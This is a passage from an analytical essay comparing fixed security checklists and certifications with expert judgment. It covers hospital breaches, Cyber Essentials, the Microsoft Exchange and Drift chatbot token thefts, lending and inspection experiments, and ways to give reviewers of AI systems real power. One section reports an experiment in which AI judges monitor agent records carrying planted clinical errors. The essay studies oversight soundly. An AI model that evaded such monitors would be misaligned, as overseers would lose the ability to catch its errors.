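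The researchers expected hospitals with more technology to have fewer breaches, but found the opposite. At the start of the period, each additional technology was associated with about 40 percent higher odds of a breach. The result hardly changed when they checked whether hospitals were buying technology after a breach. They suggest that a reputation for advanced security may attract hackers. Better detection may also explain the result, since the technologies included intrusion detection systems, which are designed to reveal breaches.

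The researchers' main explanation is symbolic adoption, which means installing a safeguard to satisfy outsiders without making it part of daily work. A hospital might buy encryption software but never train anyone to use it. Under substantive adoption, the hospital builds the safeguard into its routines.

A statistical model sorted the hospitals into two groups according to how their breaches developed over the years, and the researchers labelled the groups symbolic and substantive. Nobody visited the hospitals to check which kind of adoption they practised. Older, smaller, for-profit and religious hospitals were more likely to be in the symbolic group, mostly as organisational theory had predicted. Teaching hospitals were more likely to be in the substantive group, which the researchers had not expected.

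In the model, the yearly chance of a breach by 2013 was about 38 percentage points higher in the symbolic group. This is not strong evidence against box-ticking, because the model used breaches to form the groups, so a difference in breaches was bound to appear. Only 2 percent of all hospitals had a recorded breach that year, so the symbolic group can't have included more than about one hospital in 20. Even in the substantive group, each additional technology was associated with about 46 percent higher odds of a breach in 2005, and the figure did not fall afterwards. Symbolic adoption is plausible and fits what Delve's accuser admitted about adopting inaccurate policies, but this study supports the idea only indirectly.

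The number of breaches also depends on whether a breach at a hospital group is counted as a breach at every hospital in the group. Angst and colleagues counted this way and found 515 affected hospitals between 2005 and 2010. An earlier study that did not do this found 234.

*Proactive Versus Reactive Security Investments in the Healthcare Sector* (Kwon and Johnson, 2014) examined whether security works better when an organisation chooses it freely. The study covered 2,386 hospitals over five years, according to Johnson's *How Far Does Prevention Go When Securing Health Care Data?*. It separated investments that organisations made before any breach from those they made in response to one, and compared organisations under legal pressure to invest with those that were not.

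In the version of the model that puts a price on each safeguard, a unit of early investment lowered the breach rate by about 4 percent without legal pressure and about 1 percent with it. Investment after a breach made no measurable difference. A likely reason, given in Temple University's *Week 13 Reading Summary (HK)*, is that an organisation under a mandate may try to satisfy it instead of analysing its own threats.

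Results from the same model suggest that mandates do more good than harm. For an organisation with no security investment, the breach rate under the law was about a fifth of the rate without it. Few organisations invest nothing, so the exact figure should be treated with caution. The results are consistent with a law that raises the minimum level of security but makes each further dollar of investment less effective. Organisations that invest early without being required to are probably also better run in other ways, which the model may not fully account for.

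The same researchers later came closer to testing the effect of a certificate. From 2011 the US government paid hospitals that attested to "meaningful use" of electronic records, which included protecting the data. In *Meaningful Healthcare Security*, Kwon and Johnson (2018) matched hospitals that attested with similar ones that had not, and compared how breaches changed in each group. This method accounts for fixed differences between hospitals much better than a simple comparison does.

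| Type of breach | Soon after attestation | Later |
|---|---|---|
| By outsiders | Fewer | No further improvement |
| Accidental, by staff | More | Fewer |
| Malicious, by staff | No link found | No link found |

Meeting the standard seemed to help, but only against some threats. Accidents may have risen early on because staff were learning a new system, though hospitals may also have started to notice accidents they used to miss. Matching can't rule out that a hospital hired a better security chief around the time it attested. Still, this is some of the best evidence that a checklist can reduce breaches, and it is more favourable than the larger study of security technology.

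### Cyber Essentials and the 99 percent

The UK's Cyber Essentials scheme, launched in 2014, has the most evidence in its favour. It requires only five kinds of control: firewalls, secure settings, limits on user access, protection against malicious software, and prompt security updates. For the basic certificate, an organisation answers a questionnaire and a certification body reviews the answers. For Cyber Essentials Plus, an assessor also tests a sample of the organisation's systems. Both certificates last a year.

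The *Cyber Essentials impact evaluation* (2024), commissioned by DSIT, the government department that runs the scheme with the National Cyber Security Centre, states that the scheme's five controls mitigate 99 percent of vulnerabilities that originate on the internet. The figure comes from *Basic Cyber Hygiene*, a government-sponsored study by Such, Ciholas and colleagues. They picked 200 software vulnerabilities at random from the 10,488 published in the two years before 2015, and studied the networks of four small British companies. Of the 200, 137 applied to at least one company. Two researchers then independently assessed whether the controls would have dealt with each one.

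The controls fully mitigated 95 of the 137 vulnerabilities, or 69 percent. They partly mitigated another 40 and failed against 2. The 99 percent figure includes the partial cases. In 38 of those 40, the company would have had to wait for the software's maker to release a fix, and until then a hacker who knew of the flaw might have been able to exploit it.

Such and colleagues acknowledge that their study involved no actual attacks on the four companies. They also assumed that each company applied the controls almost perfectly, and they left out tricks such as phishing, in which a hacker persuades someone to click a link or reveal a password. They conclude that the controls fully deal with about two-thirds of the vulnerabilities they were designed for, which is still a lot for five basic measures.

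Badva, Das Chowdhury and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing Effectiveness of Cyber Essentials Technical Controls*, studied a security company's reports on 45 real attacks. They drew each attack as a tree of events and marked where a control could have blocked the hacker's path. When they looked at the whole first phase of each attack, the five Cyber Essentials controls alone would have stopped 17 of the 45. When they looked only at the earliest steps of that phase, the controls would have stopped 25. Nearly all the others needed a combination of the scheme's controls and additional ones. The most common addition, relevant in 26 incidents, was logging and monitoring, which Cyber Essentials does not include.

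These numbers probably make the scheme look worse than it is. Security companies write reports about attacks that made some progress, so the sample would not include attacks that a firewall stopped at once. However, the researchers already knew how each attack had unfolded when they decided what would have blocked it, which could make the scheme look better than it is. Neither study measures the share of all common attacks that certified organisations stop.

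The insurance figures come closest to measuring results. According to DSIT, the National Cyber Security Centre found 80 percent fewer claims in 2022 among organisations with Cyber Essentials than among others with the same insurance policy. In a speech in October 2024 (UK government's *Cyber Essentials 10 years on*), the minister responsible put the reduction at 92 percent and said the government could now "prove" that the scheme works. The minister's figure implies less than half as many claims among certified organisations as the earlier one. If 5 in 100 uncertified organisations made a claim, an 80 percent reduction would mean 1 in 100 certified organisations did, and a 92 percent reduction would mean 0.4 in 100.

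Selection alone could produce the lower of these figures. Suppose careful organisations have a 1 percent chance of making a claim and careless ones 9 percent, and the certificate has no effect. If every certified organisation is careful and half of the uncertified ones are, 1 percent of the certified and 5 percent of the uncertified make a claim, a reduction of 80 percent. The certified group is certainly unusual, since just over 31,000 of more than 5 million eligible organisations had a certificate in early 2024, according to The Record's *Trickle-down cyber economics*. But the example assumes that careless organisations claim nine times as often as careful ones, and many organisations got certified because a government contract required it, not because they were especially careful, so some of the reduction is probably real.

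The evaluation relied largely on surveys. It did not try to compare breach rates, because attacks are infrequent and organisations may not admit to them. Among organisations that had held the certificate, 82 percent were confident that the controls protected them against common threats, but those that had never held it were about as confident in their own security. The evaluators attributed this to overconfidence, which is a good reason to disregard both groups' answers.

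*Mind the security gap*, a University of Strathclyde thesis, is much more critical. It draws on a survey of large organisations, a review of every question and test in the scheme, and an interview with a former assessor. It concludes that neither level of the certificate can serve as an independent measure of assurance, and that both have problems in large organisations. The criticism is mostly about whether a certificate shows that the controls are in place everywhere, so it doesn't conflict with the finding that the controls work when they are in place.

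### The missing study of ISO 27001

There is less evidence on ISO/IEC 27001, although the certificate is much better known internationally. Researchers have studied its effect on share prices more closely than its effect on breaches. *The effect of information security certification announcements on the market value* examined 111 announcements of certification and found that the stock market reacted positively. Investors might have expected fewer breaches, or just more customers.

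A student thesis by Pandey compares certified and uncertified organisations, but it draws them from 40 major breaches. This sample can help identify which controls failed, though it can't give a breach rate because it leaves out organisations that had no major breach.

The Cyber Essentials evaluation surveyed 53 organisations that had ISO 27001 certification but not Cyber Essentials, and 42 percent said they met only some of the five basic Cyber Essentials controls. The sample is small, with a margin of error of about 13 points, and the answers are self-reported. The result is plausible, though, because ISO 27001 lets an organisation choose controls according to its own assessment of risk, so a certified company can omit a control that Cyber Essentials requires. A short list of specific measures may protect a small company better than a long standard that lets the company choose.

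Companies that sell advice have an interest in this question, as do those that sell certificates. *IT Security Planning Should Be a Top 2014 Healthcare Resolution* (2014), from Kroll, which sells security services, promotes research on hospitals with the message that comprehensive planning is worth more than checklist compliance.

### The alert called Big Yellow Taxi

Breach rates don't show who discovers a failure at a certified service. A customer discovered the 2023 intrusion into Microsoft's email service, which had ISO 27001 certification, SOC 2 reports and FedRAMP authorisation. The US Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of officials and private experts, investigated the intrusion and published its *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* in 2024.

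When someone signs in to an online service, the service issues a token that lets them in without asking for the password again. The service signs each token with a secret key so that its servers can recognise genuine ones. A hacking group linked to China had obtained a key that Microsoft created in 2016 for consumer accounts. Microsoft should have retired the key in 2021, but it replaced such keys by hand and had stopped doing so after the procedure caused a major outage. Because of a separate flaw, Microsoft's email service for businesses and governments also accepted tokens signed with the consumer key, so the hackers could forge tokens for almost any mailbox.

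The attackers read the email of more than 500 people at 22 organisations, including the US commerce secretary and the US ambassador to China. They had access to some mailboxes for at least six weeks and took about 60,000 messages from the State Department alone.

On 15 June 2023, the State Department's security staff detected unusual access to its email that Microsoft had not noticed. An alert rule the staff had written themselves, nicknamed Big Yellow Taxi, flagged unusual patterns in a log called MailItemsAccessed. The rule had raised false alarms before, and this activity could have been normal too, but they investigated and contacted Microsoft the next day. Microsoft took about ten more days to work out that the hackers were forging tokens, and then found the other victims.

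The State Department had the log only because it paid for a premium licence. Customers on cheaper plans did not get it, so equally good analysts at another agency could have missed the intrusion. After criticism, Microsoft agreed to give more customers such logs at no extra charge.

The board blamed the intrusion on a series of avoidable errors at Microsoft and called the company's security culture inadequate. Microsoft has never established how the hackers got the key. It first suggested that the key had leaked in a file saved after a software crash, and corrected this only in March 2024, although it had known for months that it had no evidence of such a file.

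A checklist could have caught part of this. ISO 27001 has a control on cryptography that covers key management, and an auditor who asked for the age of every active key would have found one overdue for retirement. The second flaw would have been harder to find, because somebody would have had to think of trying a consumer token on a government mailbox. Discovering the breach took both a fixed rule and expert judgment. The rule, Big Yellow Taxi, ran automatically, but experts had decided what it should look for and had to take its alert seriously.

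### JPMorgan's letter and the Drift chatbot

In April 2025 Patrick Opet, JPMorgan's chief information security officer, published *An open letter to third-party suppliers*, addressed to the bank's software suppliers. He wrote that suppliers were putting new features ahead of security, and asked for "continuous, demonstrable evidence that controls are working effectively" rather than reliance on annual compliance checks. Over the previous three years, incidents at several suppliers had forced the bank to act quickly, and it had cut some of those suppliers off from its systems.

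The letter is useful evidence because JPMorgan buys from very many companies and sees what happens after they pass their audits. But Opet didn't say how many of the affected suppliers had certificates, or how many certified suppliers had no incidents, so the letter has the same gap as the Korean list. JPMorgan can demand evidence that a small bank would never get.

Opet was especially worried about software that connects directly to a company's internal systems. The letter's example was an AI tool that organises calendars and has permission to read corporate email. If hackers took over the tool, they could read the email too.

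A very similar incident four months later involved Drift, an AI chatbot that Salesloft sells for business websites. Many customers had connected it to Salesforce, where they kept sales and support records. Hackers stole the tokens that Drift used for these connections and copied data from customers' Salesforce accounts between 8 and 18 August 2025. Google's security researchers estimated that the theft could have affected more than 700 organisations.

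Cloudflare, an internet security company with ISO 27001 certification, was one of the victims and published a detailed timeline. The hackers first got into its Salesforce account on 12 August. On 17 August they copied the text of its customer support cases in just over three minutes, then deleted the record of the job. Salesloft cut Drift's connections to Salesforce on 20 August. Cloudflare learned of the breach on 23 August, when Salesforce and Salesloft told it.

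Cloudflare's engineers could then reconstruct the theft from the remaining logs almost minute by minute. They searched the stolen text and found 104 access tokens for Cloudflare's own services, which they replaced. They clearly had the expertise to understand the attack, but they did not spot it while the hackers were using a connection that Cloudflare had approved.

The identity company Okta kept the hackers out of its Salesforce account with a much simpler measure. It had set the account to accept connections only from approved internet addresses, so when the hackers tried a stolen Drift token there too, Salesforce refused the connection.

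## When fixed rules beat expert judgment and when they do not

Okta's simple rule worked where Cloudflare's experts had noticed nothing, but one attack is weak evidence. Researchers have compared rules with experts since the 1950s, in psychology, medicine, lending and pollution control. Most of these studies do not involve AI, and those that do compare the algorithm with experts or use it to help them, rather than treating it as a system under review. The studies are still relevant to assurance, because people who review AI systems also have to decide where to look and when to overrule a formula.

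### Clinical and statistical prediction

The psychologist Paul Meehl made the best-known case against experts in a 1954 book. He compared two ways of using facts about a person to predict an outcome, such as whether a prisoner will reoffend on parole. In clinical prediction, a professional weighs the facts, while in statistical prediction, a formula combines them using weights derived from past cases. Meehl argued that the formula would usually do at least as well as the professional, and most studies available at the time supported this.

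In 2000 William Grove and colleagues combined 136 comparisons of formulas with professional judgment in medicine and psychology. The formulas matched or beat the professionals in most of them and did clearly worse in only a small minority. The pattern held for experienced professionals too.

One reason fixed rules can beat expert judgment is that they are consistent. A formula gives the same file the same score every time, whereas a loan officer may be stricter in the week after a large default. Suppose an officer's average opinion of each applicant, over many readings of the file, would have a correlation of 0.50 with repayment, but two readings of the same file have a correlation of only 0.70 with each other. If the variation between readings is random, a single reading has a correlation of 0.50 × √0.70 ≈ 0.42 with repayment. A formula that reproduced the officer's average opinion would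 have a correlation of 0.50, so it would predict repayment better than the officer.

Formulas also weight the facts better. People tend to give too much weight to a vivid fact, such as a confident manner in an interview, and may count the same fact twice if it appears in two forms. A statistical method sets each weight by how much the fact has helped to predict past outcomes. It also applies the same weights to every case, while a person may judge less consistently when tired.

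These results apply most directly to repetitive work, such as checking an AI system's outputs one at a time or choosing which of 200 bank models to re-examine first. They apply less directly to a validator who has to work out what could go wrong with a new model, because in most of the comparisons the researchers had already chosen the question and could check the answer later.

### Broken legs

Meehl allowed for one important exception, when someone knows a decisive fact that is too rare for the formula to include. Suppose a formula predicts that a professor will go to the cinema tonight because the professor goes nearly every week. Someone who knows that the professor broke a leg this morning should ignore the formula.

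The difficulty is that experts may see broken legs everywhere. For a yes-or-no prediction, simple arithmetic shows when overruling a formula helps:

accuracy with overrides = formula's accuracy + share of cases overruled × (2 × share of those in which the formula was wrong − 1)

Suppose a formula is right in 80 of 100 cases and an expert overrules it in 10. If the formula was wrong in 7 of the 10, the expert corrects 7 errors and adds 3, so 84 cases end up right. If it was wrong in only 3, the total falls to 76. The expert improves on the formula only if more than half of the overrides are right.

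An expert who overrules this formula breaks even if it is wrong in half the cases they choose. It is wrong in 20 percent of all cases, so the expert must be two and a half times better than chance at spotting its errors. If the formula were right 98 percent of the time, the expert would have to be 25 times better than chance. Overruling a model therefore becomes harder to justify as the model improves, unless the expert has information the model lacks or one kind of error is much worse than the other. For example, a doctor may sensibly order a blood test against a model's advice even if nine in ten such tests find nothing.

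### Lenders who could adjust the algorithm

*Machine plus man* (Costello, Down and Mehta, 2020) tested whether lenders know enough about their customers to improve on an algorithm. The lenders were companies that supplied goods to other businesses on credit. They all used Credit2B, a service whose neural network scored each customer from 0 to 100 and recommended a credit limit.

At the end of November 2018, about half of the 428 lenders, chosen at random, got a slider on their screens that let them raise or lower the recommended limit. They were to use it if they had private information about the customer. Credit risk then fell more, and sales orders rose more, for the lenders with the slider than for the others.

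*Machine + Man*, the 2019 draft by Costello, Down and Mehta, reports that lenders with the slider had a 13 percent larger reduction in late payments. They made many small cuts and fewer, larger increases, without lending more in total. This suggests that their most useful private information was good news about customers the model had undervalued.

The improvement was concentrated among privately owned customers with no social media accounts. For customers that were publicly traded or had social media accounts, lenders with the slider did no better than those without it. A supplier is most likely to have information the model lacks when a firm leaves few public traces. One note in Credit2B's files contains information no credit bureau would have: a customer's promise that "we will eventually pay you guys" because the supplier had offered good terms from the start.

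Many lenders without the slider could also depart from the recommendation, sometimes with a manager's approval, so the experiment compared more discretion with less. It followed payments for only two months after the month the slider appeared. The system did not record how lenders moved the slider, so the researchers inferred its use from the amounts lent. Costello served on Credit2B's advisory board.

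### Underwriters who competed with one

*Rise of the Machines* (Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, 2021) compares human and automated decisions more directly. One of the ten largest car lenders in the United States introduced automated underwriting in 2013 but kept its human underwriters, and it randomly assigned each application to one or the other. About 2 million applications from 4,000 dealerships led to some 140,000 loans.

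The machine's loans earned a profit of about 29.1 percent, compared with 26.4 percent for the human underwriters' loans. The machine's loans also had a default rate 1.6 percentage points lower, a reduction of 6.8 percent. The machine charged 0.44 percentage points more interest, so some of the extra profit came from higher prices rather than better predictions.

The published version of *Rise of the Machines* reports that the machine's lead over human underwriters was larger on riskier and more complex loans, where experience might be expected to help people most. People and machine did about equally well on simple, low-risk loans.

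Incentives seem to explain part of the gap. The lender required an exception and a higher interest rate for risky borrowers who wanted more than 125 percent of the car's value. It was competing with other lenders for the dealers' business, and underwriters could make a more attractive offer by keeping a loan just under that limit. The loans they approved just below the limit went to riskier borrowers than usual, at lower interest rates. After three years, the machine's loans in this range had a default rate 8 percentage points lower than the underwriters' loans. The limit did little to control the risk because the underwriters knew where it was and how to stay within it.

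The two experiments conflict less than they seem to. Costello and colleagues gave people a model and let them depart from it, while the car lender used either people or a model. Suppliers also deal with the same customers month after month and learn things that never get entered in a database. A car lender's underwriter usually works from an application from a dealer, and a model can use most of the same information.

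*The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar pattern at a small-business lender. Loan officers added more to the profit from an AI model's recommendations when they used more "soft" information, which is hard to put into a database. They added less when their own interests conflicted with the company's.

The loan officer's attitude to the AI's recommendation may also matter. ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026) describes a field experiment by Tian Lu of Arizona State University, in which loan officers made more accurate and fairer decisions when someone encouraged them to question the AI's recommendations. This result is more hopeful than those of the trials in which wrong AI advice misled trained doctors, and encouraging officers in this way costs little.

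### When the pandemic made old data misleading

Neither the suppliers nor the car lender faced a sudden economic shock during these experiments. *When Models Fail* (Khoei, 2025) compares automated and human underwriting before and after the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, using about 180,000 car loans from the finance arms of Nissan and Volkswagen. Both lenders used automated approval more often above certain credit scores, such as 720 at Nissan. Borrowers who score 719 and 721 are very similar, so comparing loans just above and just below a cutoff is a little like comparing loans that the lender assigned at random.

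Khoei found no significant difference in defaults between automated and human-approved loans before the pandemic. Afterwards, automated loans became worse relative to human-approved ones, by an estimated 3.6 percentage points for defaults within a year and 14.3 points for defaults within three years.

The second figure, 14.3 percentage points, is hard to take literally, because only 2.7 percent of loans in the sample defaulted within three years. It applies only to the few borrowers for whom the cutoff determined who assessed them. During the pandemic period, crossing the cutoff raised the chance of automated approval by only about 5.5 points, so an effect of 14.3 points corresponds to a gap of roughly 0.8 points between all borrowers just above the cutoff and all borrowers just below it. Scaling up such a small gap also magnifies any error in it. If the lenders changed something else at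 the same scores, such as their prices, the method could wrongly attribute the effect of that change to automation.

The direction of the effect is more convincing than its size, because a second comparison shows the same direction. Lenders that approved all their loans automatically did worse in the pandemic than lenders that used both methods, especially with borrowers who had low incomes or low credit scores.

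Khoei also found that human-approved loans became smaller and shorter relative to automated ones. The proposed explanation is that underwriters expected layoffs in the industries the pandemic hit hardest and distrusted credit scores that payment holidays had inflated. This is plausible, though loan records don't show what underwriters were thinking.

Machines did better with risky borrowers in Jansen and colleagues' experiment, and people did better with them in the pandemic, probably because a case can be difficult without being new. An applicant with large debts and a short credit history is difficult to assess, but a big lender has thousands of similar cases to base a formula on. In April 2020, an application from a hotel worker with a good credit score looked easy, but no past data showed what would happen to such borrowers when so many hotels closed at once. The delivery drivers in the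 earlier credit example were new in the same sense.

### Choosing which factories to inspect

A rule can also determine where experts look. In Gujarat, auditors paid by the factories they checked had reported false pollution readings. The state's pollution regulator also sends its own staff to inspect factories, but it has too few inspectors to visit every plant often.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018), in *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, worked with the regulator to increase inspections without letting officials choose which plants received the extra visits. According to J-PAL's *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, 481 of the 960 plants were assigned extra inspections. Each of these was due a visit in the first quarter of the year and had a 66 percent chance of another in each later quarter, or about three visits a year.

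Inspections more than doubled, yet the plants complied only slightly more. The random visits found fewer extreme polluters than the visits officials chose. When officials could choose, they visited half the plants less than once a year and the plants they expected to be dirtiest up to ten times a year. Duflo and colleagues used the results to model the officials' choices, and estimated that inspections chosen by officials cut pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones.

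The officials achieved this with poor information about the plants, because even weak hunches work better than choosing plants at random. Suppose 10 of 100 plants are extreme polluters and the regulator can make 20 visits. Random visits would find 2 extreme polluters on average. If the officials' hunches were right three times in ten, the visits would find 6.

Random selection is a weak benchmark, however. A rule that sent inspectors to the plants with the worst past readings might have done as well as the officials or better, but the experiment did not test one. The threefold difference is also a simulation result, unlike the small effect of the extra visits, which was measured in the experiment.

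Random inspections show how common violations are at plants that nobody suspects, which inspections chosen by officials do not. Similarly, a hospital that lets its doctors choose which AI outputs to check will probably find more errors per hour, but it needs a random sample to learn the error rate.

### The surgical checklist

In surgery, professionals apply the rule themselves. Haynes, Weiser and colleagues introduced a 19-item checklist at eight hospitals, in cities as different as Seattle, New Delhi and Ifakara in Tanzania, to improve team communication and make care more consistent (*A surgical safety checklist to reduce morbidity and mortality in a global population*, 2009). Across more than 7,600 patients, complications fell from 11 to 7 percent and deaths from 1.5 to 0.8 percent, according to The Hospitalist's *Reliance on Checklist Cuts Surgical Deaths*.

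Ontario then required its hospitals to use surgical checklists. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared operations at 101 hospitals in the three months before and the three months after each adopted a checklist. There were 109,341 operations before and 106,370 after, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Surgical safety checklists may not improve patient outcomes after all*. Patient Safety Solutions' *What's New in the Patient Safety World* reports that the complication rate went from 3.86 to 3.82 percent. The death rate was 0.71 percent before the checklists, according to NEJM Journal Watch, and did not change significantly.

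The Ontario study was large enough to rule out a benefit on the earlier scale. If the checklist had nearly halved deaths, the change would have been about nine times the standard error, too large to be lost in chance variation. But the study might well not have detected a fall of a tenth, which would have meant about 75 fewer deaths among 106,370 operations in three months. The lack of a significant effect therefore doesn't mean that the checklist was useless.

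One explanation for the gap is that many of the Ontario teams weren't really using the list, which would make this another case of symbolic adoption. Lucian Leape of the Harvard School of Public Health wrote the editorial published with the study, and The Hospitalist's *Self-reported ‘100%’ compliance unlikely* casts doubt on hospitals' own reports that they had complied. A nurse can tick 19 boxes while the surgeon is scrubbing in, and the hospital's records will look the same as if the team had stopped to talk.

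Incomplete use can't be the full explanation, since the eight hospitals in the first study did not follow every item either. Researchers have debated whether patients there benefited from the list itself or from a change in culture that came with it. Hospitals that join a trial probably want the list to work, and a government can't mandate that motivation in 101 hospitals.

Ontario also had less room for improvement, with a recorded complication rate about a third of that in the first study. Part of that difference may be due to measurement, because the Ontario figures came from administrative records, which can miss complications.

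Timing may matter too. The Incidental Economist's *Why didn't checklists make surgery safer in Ontario?* contrasts the result with Peter Pronovost's earlier work on catheter infections, where the average rate fell from 7.7 to 1.4 per 1,000 catheter-days after 16 to 18 months. The Ontario study looked at the first three months.

In its publicity for the first study, *Hospital sites demonstrate surgical safety checklist drops deaths and complications*, the Harvard School of Public Health warned that checklists must be "short, extremely simple, and carefully tested in the real world". Few of the standards that companies now apply to AI are short and extremely simple.

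### Accreditation and the week of the visit

Hospital accreditation is closer to AI management certification, because an outside body checks a whole organisation against a long standard. In 2018 Lam and colleagues compared US hospitals accredited by private bodies, such as the Joint Commission, with hospitals inspected by state agencies instead. Patients at the accredited hospitals were not clearly more likely to survive. Both groups of hospitals were inspected, so the study cannot show what would happen without inspections.

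A year earlier, Barnett and colleagues examined the weeks in which Joint Commission inspectors visited hospitals unannounced. Patients admitted in those weeks were slightly less likely to die within 30 days than patients admitted in the weeks just before or after. The inspectors could hardly have reformed a hospital within days, so staff probably took more care because they were being watched. If so, the visits helped patients only briefly, and an annual audit of an AI system could have the same weakness.

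### Which failures suit a rule

Together, the studies favour a fixed rule when the type of failure is already known, common and measurable. Examples include late payment, an unencrypted disk and a rise in a model's error rate. If a person decides such cases one at a time, the decisions become less consistent, and they may become biased if that person gains from approving them.

Rare failures are hard to predict with a formula because there are few past cases to base it on. If an AI system makes a certain dangerous error once in 10,000 cases, a hospital has to collect about 30,000 cases for a 95 percent chance of seeing it at least once. It would need far more to learn which patients are at risk. A pharmacist who knows how a drug affects damaged kidneys may be able to name those patients before the first error occurs.

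Judgment also helps when someone wants to hide a failure. People who know a rule can arrange to satisfy it, as the car lender's underwriters did just below 125 percent. They have more trouble preparing for an inspector who can investigate anything suspicious. A rule requiring random inspections provides some of the same unpredictability, though in Gujarat such inspections found fewer of the worst offenders.

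People most often argue for experts by pointing to new failures, but the evidence for experts is weakest there. Grove and colleagues could compare professionals with formulas because the same kinds of outcome had occurred many times, and a new failure has no such record. After it happens, people remember the expert who predicted it and forget those who predicted something else. Khoei's results are encouraging, but they come from one shock in one market, and from underwriters who had assessed car loans for years. A security engineer trying to foresee how an AI agent will misbehave has much less comparable experience.

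## How to give expert review the power to stop a system

Experts have a limited record of catching new failures, so an organisation that relies on them should measure what they catch and make sure somebody acts on it. Fixed checklists can handle the known failures, which frees the experts to look for unlisted ones.

Experts need certain powers and protections to be able to stop a system, and the evidence for these is uneven. A randomised trial supports changing who pays the reviewer, while the evidence for a deadline comes mostly from what went wrong at FedRAMP.

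### Who appoints and pays the reviewer

The team that wants to launch a system should not choose its reviewer. Inside a bank or hospital, a board committee could appoint the chief reviewer, set their pay and have the sole right to dismiss them. For outside reviewers, a regulator or industry body could copy the trial in Gujarat. It would collect a fee from every company, assign assessors at random and pay someone else to repeat part of the assessors' work.

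The parts of that scheme support one another. Duflo and colleagues point out that fixing the fee in advance stops an auditor whom the client can't dismiss from demanding a high price for a good report. A generous fee also gives the auditor more to lose from being caught misreporting. When they published the trial in 2013, they knew of no reform that had fundamentally changed the incentives of third-party auditors. Three former heads of the US securities regulator had argued unsuccessfully for making companies change their financial auditors regularly.

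Customers could also pay for the assessment. Duflo and colleagues cite a comparison of two credit rating agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by those companies and the other by investors. The ratings differed more where the agency paid by the companies seemed to have more business at stake. Twenty hospitals that want the same software could share the cost of one assessor who works for them.

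Rotating reviewers makes it harder for a company to win them over, but Laux (2023) notes in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence* that auditors need time to learn how to vet AI systems. The paper suggests combining some rotation with a minimum standard of competence. A bank with two reviewers could replace one of them every two years, so that the other always knows the system.

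### Access, refusal and delay

A reviewer needs access to the system's data and logs, and must be able to run new cases through it. The buyer should require this in the purchase contract, because a vendor has little reason to agree to it after the sale.

An experiment with AI reviewers shows how much access to a system's records matters. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (Ghafouri, 2026) tested six AI models on correct records of AI agents working in a simulated hospital system and on 416 copies, each with one planted error, such as a tenfold overdose or a skipped laboratory check. When the models saw only the agent's final answer, they could not tell the correct and faulty versions apart, and they flagged more than half of the correct ones as unsafe. When they could see the agent's actions and the hospital system's responses, they caught most of the errors and their false alarm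 rate fell to 7 percent. People may make better use of partial evidence, but they cannot find a skipped check either if the final answer reads the same with or without it.

The right to block a launch works best when the system stays off until the reviewer approves it. If the system goes live unless the reviewer objects, it can launch unreviewed simply because the reviewer was busy.

Somebody must still be able to overrule the reviewer, who will sometimes be wrong. That should be a named executive outside the team that built or bought the system, who writes down the objection, the reason for rejecting it and what result would prove the reviewer right, and sends the board a copy. Any condition attached to an approval needs an owner and a date, and the approval should lapse if nobody meets it. The condition that JPMorgan's validators set had no such consequence. Over time, the written records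 also show how often the overruled reviewers were right. If a bank has overruled 20 objections and 8 of the predicted failures have happened, its board has good grounds for wanting fewer objections overruled.

The right to refuse a system loses its value if use keeps growing during a long review, as happened with FedRAMP's review of GCC High. A pilot that starts with 50 users and doubles every month has 3,200 after six months and more than 200,000 after a year. The organisation should therefore cap the number of users until the review ends, and set a deadline for the review. If the vendor has not supplied the evidence by, say, day 30, the reviewer should reject the application. The deadline has to bind the reviewer too, because patients also lose out when a good system is delayed. If the reviewer is late, the case should pass to a second reviewer, because automatic approval would reward a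 vendor for making its evidence slow to read.

Finally, reviewers need protection when they dissent. The board could examine any dismissal or pay cut that comes within a year of a reviewer's serious objection, and reviewers could have the right to take their objections to the regulator. Secrecy alone isn't enough, since it kept FedRAMP from publicly using the assessors' doubts about Microsoft. A better rule would let a regulator demand the missing evidence without revealing who asked for it.

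### Turning a discovery into a test

When an expert finds a new kind of failure, the organisation should add it to the list. The expert writes a test case with an input, the correct result and the largest acceptable error, and software runs the test after every update. In the earlier credit example, a script could compare new borrowers with past ones every night and warn someone when the mix of borrowers changed.

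Rules and judgment caught different errors in Ghafouri's experiment. A rule-based checker found 71 percent of the planted errors, a majority of the AI judges found 87 percent, and together they found 97 percent. The checker caught all 38 skipped laboratory checks but none of the 60 orders with a wrong medical code. The majority of the judges caught all 60 of those orders. The benchmark's own grading program, which mostly assessed final results, accepted all 38 skipped checks.

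Automatic tests lose value once developers build systems to pass them, much as the car lender's underwriters learned to stay just under a limit. Experts should keep some test cases secret and replace them regularly.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act makes some of these powers compulsory. Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) summarises what those people must be able to do: understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, interpret the output correctly, override it and stop the system. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to assign this oversight to competent, trained staff with enough authority. Together, these articles resemble the US bank regulators' idea of effective challenge, but they have the force of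 law.

These duties don't apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but an amending regulation that came into force on 27 July delayed them, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. The new date is 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, which according to the National Law Review include those used in credit assessment. For AI built into regulated products such as medical devices, it is 2 August 2028, according to the law firm VdA.

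Laux found little guidance in the draft Act on what makes oversight effective or which qualifications an overseer needs. Article 14 of the Act covers the authority to override an output or stop a system in use, but not a right to block its launch. Before a sale, the developer checks its own compliance or uses an outside body. Laux warns that outside bodies may want to please the developers who choose them, which is the problem the Gujarat trial addressed.

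The rule on automation bias also puts much of the burden on the developer. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that this neglects how design and working conditions cause the bias. Even if a developer warns clinicians about the bias on every screen, they will approve outputs hastily if the hospital gives them only seconds to review each one.

Article 14 does not require a person to approve every output. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) argues that someone who monitors a system and has real power to intervene may protect people better than someone who approves each decision without scrutiny. With AI agents, intervention may come too late, and *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) suggests that effective oversight may also require planning for an agent's behaviour before it acts.

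### Can oversight rules make bad systems look safe?

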